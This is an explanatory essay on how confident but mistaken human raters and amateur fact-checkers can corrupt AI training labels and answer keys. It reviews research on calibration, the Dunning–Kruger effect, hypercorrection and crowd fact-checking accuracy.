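# When Confident Non-Expert Overseers Are Wrong About the Facts They Police

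## What it means for an overseer to be confidently wrong

Companies that build AI assistants rely on *overseers*, people whose judgments of an AI's output are used to correct, score or train it. Overseers include contractors paid to compare answers, users who press a thumbs-down button, and volunteers who write fact-checks. Few of them are specialists in the subject of the answer they are judging, and some of their judgments are false. A *confident error* is a false judgment that an overseer states with high certainty.

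Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Pennsylvania and it correctly answers Harrisburg. A *rater*, an overseer whom a company or researcher recruits to judge answers, is sure that the capital is Philadelphia and marks the answer wrong. The rater is making an honest effort but sees no reason to look anything up. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked a panel of people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most made the same mistake.

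### How a rating turns into training

The best-known use of such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people's ratings favour. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. It starts from a model that can already hold a question-and-answer conversation, and goes roughly like this:

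1. The model writes two answers to the same question. Say one names Harrisburg and the other Philadelphia.
2. A rater picks the better one. The record of that choice is a *preference label*.
3. Engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, on a large collection of preference labels. Given any answer, it outputs a number that predicts how much raters would favour it.
4. The first model, now called the *policy*, writes many new answers. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

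Nobody looks up the capital of Pennsylvania between the second step and the fourth. The reward model learns only from the labels. One mistaken label in a large collection probably has very little effect, but if enough labels favour Philadelphia, the model will give that answer the higher score.

The label also records little of what the rater thought. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative shown. If a rater has to choose between Philadelphia and Pittsburgh as the capital of Pennsylvania, either choice produces a usable label, but both answers are wrong. The label also loses most of the information about how strongly the rater preferred one answer. Anthropic's early RLHF work collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a binary signal before training the reward model.

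Overseers' judgments also reach models in other ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. A user can also type "no, it's Philadelphia", and that correction can affect the rest of the conversation even without further training. Volunteers write fact-checks that a platform may show to the public or feed to a model. The researchers who write the answer key for a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) are overseers as well. Their mistakes have unusually wide effects, because one wrong entry in the key counts against every model that gets the question right.

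Developers rely less on human labels for this than they did in 2022. Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, they train on the result of the check, and language models now write and grade much of the rest. But Lambert reports in the September 2026 version of the book that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people still have to create the ground-truth labels behind benchmarks.

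### Taste, fact, and which errors average out

RLHF developed around questions that have no single correct answer. Lambert, for example, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and prints both results. No reference work can settle which poem is better, but one can settle who is president of the United States. Both kinds of question produce the same kind of preference label, and most real answers involve both. A rater who knows that the Philadelphia answer has the capital wrong might still prefer it because it is friendlier and better organised. The rater's priorities would be questionable, but the rater would not be mistaken about the capital.

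Agreement between raters is a poor measure of accuracy, because raters can share a mistake. Two raters who both believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will agree with each other completely. Disagreement is also an unreliable measure of error, since some of it reflects taste. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among the people who labelled training data for OpenAI. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate error from disagreement where raters give grades. If one rater grades a pair of answers good and normal, and another grades them good and bad, the paper treats the difference as legitimate because both raters put the same answer first. A rater who thinks the capital is Philadelphia and one who knows it is Harrisburg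 would put different answers first.

For training, the most important distinction among factual errors is between independent and shared ones. An *independent error* is a slip by one rater that other raters are no more likely to make, such as clicking the wrong button. A *shared error* is a mistake that many raters make on the same item.

If voters err independently and are on average even slightly better than chance, the majority of a large crowd will very probably be right. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) discusses alongside the Philadelphia question. For example, if each rater is independently right with probability 0.7, the majority of three raters is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78, and the majority of eleven is right with probability of about 0.92.

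If each rater has only a 0.3 chance of being right on a question, the same arithmetic means that adding raters makes the result worse. A majority vote of three raters is right about 22% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 8%. A pool of raters can be right 70% of the time over a whole test that still contains many questions like this.

Something similar happened when Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to price twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, while the panel's majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues attribute this to the professionals' shared knowledge that expensive works are rare, which a vote counts again for each voter. The professionals were judging works in their own field, so expertise alone does not remove a shared error.

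Letting people confer may not help either. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* calls questions tricky when they suggest a single compelling wrong answer. In its laboratory experiments, participants often gave wrong answers confidently, and social influence made matters worse.

A second check has the same weakness if the checker shares the first rater's bias. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a method of quality control for labelled data, gives an example in which an annotator favours a longer but incorrect answer and two later inspections pass the label. A naive calculation would treat the two passes as independent evidence, so if each inspector were right four times in five, the odds in the label's favour would rise sixteenfold. But the passes may carry almost no information about which answer is correct if both inspectors simply like long answers.

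### Why certainty makes a wrong label hard to find

Confidence and correctness can combine in four ways. In the Harrisburg case they come out as follows.

| | The rater's judgment is right | The rater's judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | Marks Harrisburg correct and moves on | Marks Harrisburg wrong and moves on |
| **Unsure** | Marks Harrisburg correct, perhaps after a search | Marks Harrisburg wrong, but might have searched, skipped the item or asked for help |

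A rater who is wrong but unsure tends to show it. They may choose "skip" or "tie" if those buttons are available, or answer differently when shown the same item a week later. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels come from people who have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it. They propose that developers look for such labels with consistency checks, such as repeating items across sessions.

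A confident error can pass all of those checks. The rater who believes the answer is Philadelphia may give the same verdict next week, when the question is reworded, and when the two answers are swapped. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar pattern for genuine preferences, which they recommend keeping. They acknowledge a related gap, which is that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look highly reliable while measuring the wrong thing. They are mostly concerned with value judgments, where there may be no fact to be wrong about, so this is more a limit on what their method can find than an objection to it.

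Asking raters how sure they are would help with the bottom row of the table. For the top row, Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and stated confidence together can be insufficient, even with ideal respondents. In their demonstration, people share some evidence, each receive one private clue, and reason from both without error.

Suppose the evidence everyone shares on the Philadelphia question favours "yes" by 7 to 5. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 people in 21 would receive a clue pointing to yes. Since it is not, 2 in 3 do. By Bayes' rule, someone with a yes clue should be 2/3 sure of yes, and someone with a no clue should be 5/6 sure of no.

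A panel can produce the same votes and confidences when its majority is right, as in a hypothetical poll on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. We assume that the common evidence favours "no" by 2 to 1, and that 2 people in 3 receive a yes clue if Columbia is the capital and 1 in 6 if it is not. Yes voters are again 2/3 sure, no voters are 5/6 sure, and two thirds of the panel votes yes. This record is identical to the one for Philadelphia, where the majority is wrong, so any formula that uses only votes and confidences must give the same result for both.

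Real respondents behaved in a broadly similar way. On both questions, people who voted yes were about as confident as people who voted no. Stated confidence can still be useful, but its *calibration*, or how closely it matches the share of judgments that prove correct, depends heavily on the kind of question.

### Where confident errors come from

The Philadelphia answer is a common and fairly reasonable misconception. A 2017 news article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences on the experiment attributes it to Philadelphia being a large and historically significant city, which is true and is decent evidence that a city is the capital, but is misleading here. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) collected 817 similar questions that they expected some people to get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles a lot leads to arthritis or whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Models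 learn the same misconceptions from human text, and among the models tested in 2021, the largest were generally the least truthful. So a model can give a false answer that the rater also believes, and the rater will confidently approve it.

The way an answer is written can also make a rater confidently wrong. Length is the best-documented example, and Lambert also lists formatting habits and *prefix bias*, in which the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on the choice. A rater influenced by any of these can get a false belief they didn't hold before from the answer itself, along with the feeling of having understood the matter.

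Raters are usually right to search, but a search that turns up poor material can make a doubtful rater certain of a wrong answer. Five web pages that repeat one mistaken source look like five confirmations. A rater who searches "Philadelphia capital" may land on a page about the city's years as the national capital and read no further.

The last source is outdated knowledge, which is the most likely to mislead people who know the subject. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerned maps built out of polynomials. It claimed that if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, so that the map can be undone near every point, then a single polynomial map undoes the whole thing. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three variables. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian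 conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the map explicitly. A short calculation confirms that its determinant is −2 everywhere and that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo the map.

A rater who studied mathematics some years ago might read an answer stating that a conjecture is false in three dimensions, remember the conjecture as open, and mark the answer wrong. The rater's belief was true throughout their time as a mathematician, and every older textbook supports it. It is still partly true, because the conjecture remains open in two dimensions. A lay rater who had never heard of the conjecture would at least have known to look it up.

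Even checking the fact with an AI assistant could have made a rater surer of the false answer. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that the premise was not quite right and that nobody had found a counterexample. The user was correct, and Claude's information was out of date.

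### What counts as a known answer

To judge a rater wrong, researchers need to compare the rating with a *known answer*, a label established with more care than the rating itself. The amount of extra care varies greatly between studies.

Formal proof is one of the strictest ways to check a claim. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the new counterexample in Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step. Few of the questions raters see can be checked this strictly.

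More often, researchers write the answers themselves and cite a source. Lin and colleagues gave every TruthfulQA question a set of true and false reference answers with a supporting source, often a Wikipedia page or something similar. They then used two outsiders to test the reference answers. One looked at 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of them. The other answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. The researchers suspect that the outsiders caused some of these disagreements by making mistakes because they had too little time. That may well be so, but the figures alone don't show whether the outsiders or the reference answers were wrong.

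Where no source settles the matter, studies rely on agreement among experts, which is a weaker standard when the experts disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental-health answers, argues that a benchmark built on such ratings measures agreement with one part of expert opinion. Known answers can also become outdated. An answer key written in 2025 that lists the Jacobian conjecture as open in every dimension above one was correct at the time, but a grader who uses it now will mark the right answer wrong.

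Errors in the answer key can make raters look more or less accurate than they are, depending on whether the raters share those errors. Suppose a rater is actually right on 90% of a set of two-choice questions and the key is wrong on 6%. If their errors are independent, they match on 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06, or about 85%, of the questions, and the rater looks less accurate than they are. If the rater makes every mistake in the key, they match on 96%, because the shared mistakes count as correct answers.

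## How well people's confidence tracks their accuracy

Researchers can measure people's calibration when they know the correct answer to each question. A well-calibrated person is right on about 60% of the answers they call 60% likely, and on nearly all the answers they call certain. *Overconfidence* is a person's mean confidence minus the share of their answers that are correct. *Resolution* is how much more likely a person is to be right when they are more confident.

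People can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a rater marks 100 AI answers as true or false and says each time how sure they are:

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| All (mean 78%) | 100 | 62 | 62% |

The rater is overconfident by 16 percentage points, but their confidence still has some resolution, because the share correct rises with it. A developer who knew these figures could read "100%" as 80%. Discarding the 40 least certain labels would raise the share correct from 62% to 70%, although the six errors that the rater was certain about would remain. Another rater who said "62%" every time and was right 62% of the time would not be overconfident, but their confidence would be useless for finding mistakes.

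### How often certain people are wrong

In *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977), participants chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that they had chosen correctly. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right roughly 70% to 85% of the time.

The researchers also asked for odds, in case people were just bad at using percentages. In this version, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States. When they put the odds of being right at 100 to 1, they were right about 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or higher, they were wrong at least one time in ten. They were also willing to bet money on these judgments.

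These figures depend a lot on the questions. Overconfidence is largest on hard questions and shrinks as they get easier, until people become slightly underconfident. To explain this, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger relies on a cue, such as which one has a famous football team, and is about as confident as the cue is usually reliable. That confidence matches accuracy well for cities picked at random, but it is too high on questions where the usual cue points to the wrong city, which quiz writers and psychologists tend to favor. When researchers sample questions representatively, overconfidence shrinks and sometimes disappears.

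The chance that a rater who is certain is wrong may be much lower than 20% on ordinary questions and much higher on a misleading one, so it would be a mistake to assume 20% in every case.

### When the surer person is likelier to be wrong

A developer can correct for overconfidence if more confident answers are still more accurate, but on some questions they aren't. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) traces this finding to an odd result from the 1970s. He had asked people to match foreign words with their English meanings, including words from languages they had never heard of. For example, they had to say which of "chou" and "mei" means beautiful and which means ugly. They were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance, and they seemed to know when they were right. Their accuracy rose from 54% on the guesses they called wild to 66% on the ones they felt most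 confident about.

Koriat then repeated the experiment with many word pairs that most people get wrong. On those pairs, people felt surer of their wrong guesses than of their right ones. Their confidence tracked how popular a guess was, and in the earlier experiment the popular guess was usually correct.

The 2008 experiment tested the same idea on general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students at the University of Haifa answered 105 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat sorted the questions by whether at least 28 of the 41 students had chosen the same answer. He measured resolution, or how well confidence tracks accuracy, with a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. Zero means confidence does not predict accuracy, and a negative value means more confident answers are more likely to be wrong.

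| Question type | Questions | Overconfidence | Confidence–accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority chose the right answer | 35 | about −3 points | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | about 12 points | +0.04 |
| Clear majority chose the wrong answer | 13 | about 46 points | −0.24 |

On the 13 questions that most students got wrong, students' answers were right only 23% of the time, but the students were 69% sure on average. Those who gave the wrong answer were also a little surer than those who gave the right one (about 70% versus 66%). Koriat could compare 39 students, and 29 of them showed this pattern.

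People were surer of answers that came to them quickly, whatever the type of question. Quick answers were more often right on questions that most people got right, but more often wrong on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat argues that this happens because people trust whatever comes easily, on every type of question, and cannot tell when a question is misleading. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern when people compared things by eye, and a review by Koriat and Adiv (2015) describes it in several other kinds of task.

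Developers who gave more confident raters more weight in a vote would still get the wrong answer on Koriat's misleading questions. The wrong answer already has about 77% of the votes on those questions, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence would raise that to about 78%. Weighting by confidence mostly strengthens whatever the majority already thinks, which is one reason the "surprisingly popular" method also has people predict other people's answers.

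The reversal appeared in both the weaker half of Koriat's students, who got 53% of the questions right, and the stronger half, who got 63%. Koriat deliberately collected deceptive questions, so the 13 questions don't show how common they are.

### Whether the least skilled are the surest

The popular explanation for confident error, that incompetent people don't know they are incompetent, comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999). They tested people on humour, grammar and logic, then asked how well they had done. The lowest-scoring quarter came in at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that these people suffer a "dual burden" because the knowledge needed to write a grammatical sentence, for example, is also needed to recognise one, so people who lack it make mistakes and can't see them.

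Much of that gap would appear even if people had no idea how they did. Suppose everybody guesses a rank at random around the 65th percentile, because most people think they are a bit better than average. The bottom quarter is at the 12.5th percentile on average, so it overestimates itself by 52.5 points. The top quarter is at the 87.5th, so it underestimates itself by 22.5. This looks very much like the Dunning–Kruger effect, although skilled and unskilled people in this imaginary group equally lack insight. The real students' guesses were close to this pattern. Scientific American notes that the highest scorers thought they had beaten 68% of their peers, only six points more than the lowest scorers did.

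Luck adds to the effect because a test score reflects both skill and chance. The bottom quarter includes people who were unlucky, and because their scores understate their ability, their reasonable self-estimates look inflated. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both*, repeated the study and found that regression and the general better-than-average tendency could account for the lopsided errors. When they removed either one, the pattern disappeared. A reply in The Psychologist defends the original theory and argues that other tests avoid the regression problem, such as checking whether medical students who fail a resuscitation test realise that they failed.

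Two later studies examined the question with better data, and their findings disagree less than their titles suggest. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) gave Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic tests to paid online workers, about 3,500 for each test. On average, the workers got 10.2 of the 20 grammar questions right but thought they had got 12.5, and got 9.5 logic questions right but thought they had got 10.9.

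Jansen and colleagues then compared two mathematical models of how people arrive at such estimates. In both, a person starts with some expectation of how good they are and updates it after each question according to whether they think they got it right, which they sometimes misjudge. One model gives everybody the same chance of misjudging. The other follows the Dunning–Kruger theory and lets that chance fall as the person's score rises. It fitted better in both studies, but the difference in insight between low and high scorers was moderate. In the best-fitting version for grammar, somebody with a score of zero misjudges whether an answer was right 45% of the time, and somebody with a perfect score does so 35% of the time. For logic, the range is 50% to 35%. These percentages depend on the model's other assumptions, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

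In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues gave 151 students and alumni two-choice puzzles about patterns of shapes and asked how confident they were after each answer. To remove regression to the mean, they ranked people's skill on 48 puzzles and measured their self-knowledge on a separate 90. Poor performers' confidence contained less information about which answers were right, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. But it contained about as much as their performance allowed, so the researchers found no sign that poor performers were worse at judging themselves once performance was taken into account. Poor performers were also less confident than good ones. The researchers conclude that low scores, rather than poor self-knowledge, produced nearly all of the pattern Kruger and Dunning reported.

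People with little skill at a task are worse at telling which of their answers are right, so their resolution is lower. Contrary to the popular version, they don't seem to be surer of themselves than skilled people. The weaker half of Koriat's students were less confident than the stronger half (68% against 72%), but they were more overconfident (by 15 points against 9) because the gap in accuracy was larger than the gap in confidence. Some of the difference in overconfidence is probably also regression to the mean, since he used the same test to split the group. A developer probably couldn't find bad raters by looking for the most confident ones.

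Asking raters to judge their own ability wouldn't work much better. For *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) surveyed 8,285 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. Respondents rated the accuracy of twelve headlines, eight from mainstream outlets and four false, shown in the format Facebook used at the time. They then ranked their own ability to recognise made-up news against that of other Americans. On average they placed themselves 22 percentiles too high, and about three in four overestimated their rank.

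The gap between the bottom quarter's actual and self-estimated rank is open to the same objection as Kruger and Dunning's. The correlation between self-ranking and actual performance is more useful to anyone recruiting raters, and it was only 0.08 in one survey and 0.10 in the other. The bottom quarter put itself at about the 63rd percentile and the top quarter at the 74th. A test with twelve headlines measures skill only roughly, which lowers the correlation, but the correlation would still have been higher if self-rankings predicted skill well.

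Lyons and colleagues also found that overconfident people were more willing to like or share false stories, especially ones that suited their politics. It is less clear that overconfidence was the cause. The study is correlational, as they acknowledge, and its main measure subtracts actual skill from self-rated skill, so an unskilled person counts as overconfident almost automatically. When the researchers separated the two, people who rated themselves highly were still more willing to share false stories, but they were no worse at telling true stories from false ones.

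### What happens when sure people see the right answer

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that people were most likely to correct the errors they had been surest of. In their experiment, people answered questions and rated their confidence, saw the correct answers, and were tested again. The researchers had expected confident errors to be the hardest to correct, because a confident answer should be strongly established in memory and interfere with the correct one.

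Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*. When both the old error and the correct answer came to mind on the second test, participants nearly always knew which was correct, so they hadn't simply forgotten their old answers. One plausible reason is surprise. Someone who was sure that Pennsylvania's capital was Philadelphia and learns that it is Harrisburg has more reason to take notice than someone who was guessing.

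Corrections of confident errors may not last. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh report that people who had answered science questions still showed the effect a week later, but some of their confident errors had come back. A rater who learns the right answer during training could plausibly be marking it wrong again a week later.

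A bigger limitation is the source of the correct answer. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) adds the condition that people must receive the correct answer as feedback. In these experiments, a researcher with an answer key provided it, and participants had little reason to doubt it. A rater who marks "Harrisburg" wrong has already seen the right answer from the model, but didn't accept it because the model's answer was what they were supposed to be checking.

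The experiments are good evidence that confident people can change their minds when a source they trust corrects them. They don't show that people will accept a correction from the AI they are overseeing, or from another rater who disagrees with them. The effect is more relevant to a developer who already knows the answers to some questions and can show raters their mistakes.

### Confidence in an AI's answers

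In most of the experiments so far, people rated their confidence in their own answers. Raters usually judge someone else's answer, often a fluent paragraph on a subject they know little about. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied a situation much closer to this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

The researchers recruited 301 English speakers in the United States through the research platform Prolific. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school and professional subjects. A small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions, and the researchers told participants not to look those up.

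Steyvers and colleagues measured resolution as the probability that a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The imaginary rater in the table of 100 judgments would score 0.64, counting ties as half. The real participants averaged 0.59 for GPT-3.5's answers, 0.60 for PaLM 2's and 0.59 for GPT-4o's. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored considerably higher, between 0.75 and 0.78.

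The models' explanations therefore did not convey all the information the models had about their own reliability. Participants were also clearly overconfident in the models on the multiple-choice questions, often giving high probabilities to wrong answers.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the model's answer and how confident it was. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but resolution didn't. It averaged 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the version with no explanation, with moderate statistical evidence of no difference.

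The participants' own answers help explain why. On the multiple-choice questions, they also picked an answer themselves after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, not far above the 25% they would have got by picking one of the four options at random. The model had been right on 39% of those questions, so overruling it made the results slightly worse on average.

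In cases where the model's wording matched its internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer it gave a low probability, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They didn't choose better answers, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you what the right one is. A rater could still skip the item or pass it to a specialist.

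The overconfidence figures warrant caution because the models are several generations old and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models were therefore right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expect a model to be right 80% of the time will look badly overconfident on a test like that, but the same expectation would make them underconfident by 15 points if the model were right 95% of the time. Neither figure measures whether they could find the wrong answers. The poor resolution is more worrying, since a better model doesn't obviously make it easier for a non-specialist to pick out its remaining errors.

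### What carries over to paid rating

Quiz and headline experiments can show how confidence goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so at work, because researchers choose the questions, sometimes because people get them wrong. Hypercorrection research is also biased towards the laboratory. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) notes that most of this research used trivia, and examines hypercorrection in a college horticulture class instead.

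Raters also work under different conditions, some more favorable and some less. They can usually search the web, which most of these participants couldn't, and some have detailed guidelines. But they also judge long answers that may contain a dozen claims, and a rater can be sure of the answer as a whole without having thought about the one claim that is false. Feedback probably matters too. Jansen and colleagues mention that weather forecasters judge their own accuracy much better than most people do, and forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Raters who are never told which of their labels were wrong can't learn from their mistakes in this way.

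Rating forms often collect strength of preference, which is also different from the confidence measured in the experiments. A rater who marks one answer "much better" than another is reporting the size of the difference, and may be only 60% sure that it exists. Another rater may be certain that an answer is "slightly better" because it gets one date right. Treating strength of preference as confidence would overstate the first rater's confidence and understate the second's.

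Developers can measure raters' calibration by mixing questions with known answers into the normal work and asking raters how likely each of their answers is to be right. Koriat's results suggest that the outcome would depend largely on which questions are used. If the test contains only questions that most people get right, nearly every rater will appear to have good resolution, and the developer will learn very little about how they behave on questions like the one about Philadelphia.

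## Experiments on amateur fact-checking

Amateur fact-checkers do a job much like rating AI answers, since they decide whether what someone else wrote is true. Social media companies turned to them because professionals are scarce. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, compare Facebook's roughly two billion daily users with a few hundred fact-checking organisations worldwide. Facebook and Twitter began collecting ordinary people's judgments, and Twitter's programme later became Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X.

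Two studies from the autumn of 2021 seemed to contradict each other about how well amateur crowds check facts. Small groups of untrained people matched professional fact-checkers in one study, but no crowd did in the other.

### Two crowds, two results

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, mostly because they looked likely to be false, dealt with civic or health topics, or were spreading widely. They dropped articles with dead links or no factual claim near the top, then picked 207 of the rest at random. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read only the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated each article on seven scales related to accuracy, taking about 36 seconds per article.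 Half the participants also saw which website had published each article.

Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles. The correlation between two professionals' ratings averaged 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and Allen and colleagues used this as the standard for the crowd. Eight lay people who could see the publisher's name met it, with an average rating that correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, not significantly lower than 0.62. Without the publisher's name, it took twelve people to meet the standard. With 22 people and the publisher's name, the correlation reached 0.66, significantly higher than the one between professionals.

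The researchers also used the crowd's ratings to sort articles into true and not true. Their score was the chance that a random true article gets a higher rating than a random article that isn't true, so guessing would score 0.5. Crowds of 26 scored 0.86 with the publisher's name and 0.83 without it. Crowds scored 0.90 to 0.92 on the 102 articles where all three professionals had given the same verdict, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 on the other 105.

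Individual participants often misjudged articles that the crowd got right, so the result gives less reason to trust a single rater's label. Participants who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the professionals. Using only the better half of participants didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to reach the professional standard.

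For *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel, Sanderson and colleagues selected the most popular new article each day from each of three groups of low-quality news sites, which were left-leaning, right-leaning, and without a clear leaning. About 90 Americans from a survey firm and a group of professionals from major news outlets judged each article within 72 hours of publication. This produced 12,883 judgments of 135 articles. According to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, there were six professionals, and the researchers grouped the lay judgments into crowds of one to 25 people.

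The study treated the professionals' most common verdict as the correct answer. Sanderson and Tucker, who worked on the study, report that an individual professional agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds that simply voted matched the professionals' verdict less than 63% of the time, and crowds made up only of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Two machine-learning methods that took the crowd's answers as input reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test. One method used answers from 25 ordinary people, and the other used answers from ten people with high political knowledge.

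### Why the results differ

Sanderson and Tucker give three main reasons. First, all of their articles came from sites known for false stories, while Facebook's selection included mainstream outlets, whose articles people seem to judge better. Second, many of Facebook's articles were months or years old when people rated them, so the truth was better established. Third, Allen's participants saw only the headline and opening, while Godel's saw the whole article.

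Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three professionals, but compared each professional with only one other. An average of three is steadier, so it is easier to match. If the professionals used the scales in similar ways, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average would correlate at only about 0.57 with a typical one of them, below the 0.62 between professionals. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) also found in the appendix to Allen's paper that even fifty lay people did slightly worse than one professional when both were scored the same way.

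Chance could account for much of the gap in Godel's study. Resnick and colleagues point out that a crowd with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score anywhere from 57% to 73% on 135 articles. The benchmark is uncertain too, because leaving one professional out shrinks the panel that sets the right answer, and 2–2 votes counted as "not misinformation". It is unclear whether this made the professionals look better or worse.

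Resnick and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 368 articles from both projects. They collected 54 lay ratings of each article, split equally between liberals, moderates and conservatives. They scored both crowds and journalists by how well their ratings predicted the rating of one journalist who had been left out. When lay people read the full article and did no further research, about eight of them predicted that rating as well as one other journalist did, but all 54 together predicted it less well than two journalists did.

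The results were similar for both sets of articles, so article selection is a less convincing explanation. The crowd agreed less with the journalists on the articles from low-quality sites that Godel and colleagues had analysed, but the journalists also agreed less with one another on those articles. The experiment can't rule out timing as an explanation, because the lay raters saw the articles weeks to months after publication. Resnick's raters had also passed a short test of political knowledge and of the instructions, and Godel's survey panel may not have met the same standard. Facebook paid for the work, and Resnick had consulted for the company.

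### When professionals disagree

All of these scores depend on professionals who often disagree. Allen's three professionals chose from four verdicts: true, misleading, false and can't tell. They were unanimous on 49.3% of the articles and gave three different verdicts on 8.7%, so on average, two of them agreed about 63% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.38.

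Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the professionals' disagreements. Allen and colleagues had them spend up to half an hour on each of 20 trial articles and then discuss their largest disagreements, which turned out to be reasoned. Four experienced journalists who rated the same 207 articles agreed only a little more, with an average correlation of 0.67. Allen and colleagues also cite a comparison of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, two established fact-checking organisations, that found a correlation of 0.66. The professionals agreed less on political articles, where their correlation was 0.56, than on non-political ones, where it was 0.69.

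An article can be accurate sentence by sentence and still mislead, so some of these disagreements are about how to weigh an article as a whole. A question like whether Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania leaves much less room for that kind of disagreement. When two professionals rate an article "misleading" and one rates it "true", a lay person who answers "true" counts as wrong, even though they would be right if one more professional had agreed with them. This must explain some of the crowd's lower score on disputed articles, and a larger crowd would not fix it.

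### Searching for a false story

Godel's team also wondered whether people would do better if they looked things up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). As before, they used popular articles and took the most common verdict of a professional panel as the known answer, but this time the articles came from mainstream sites as well as low-quality ones. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to call a false or misleading article true.

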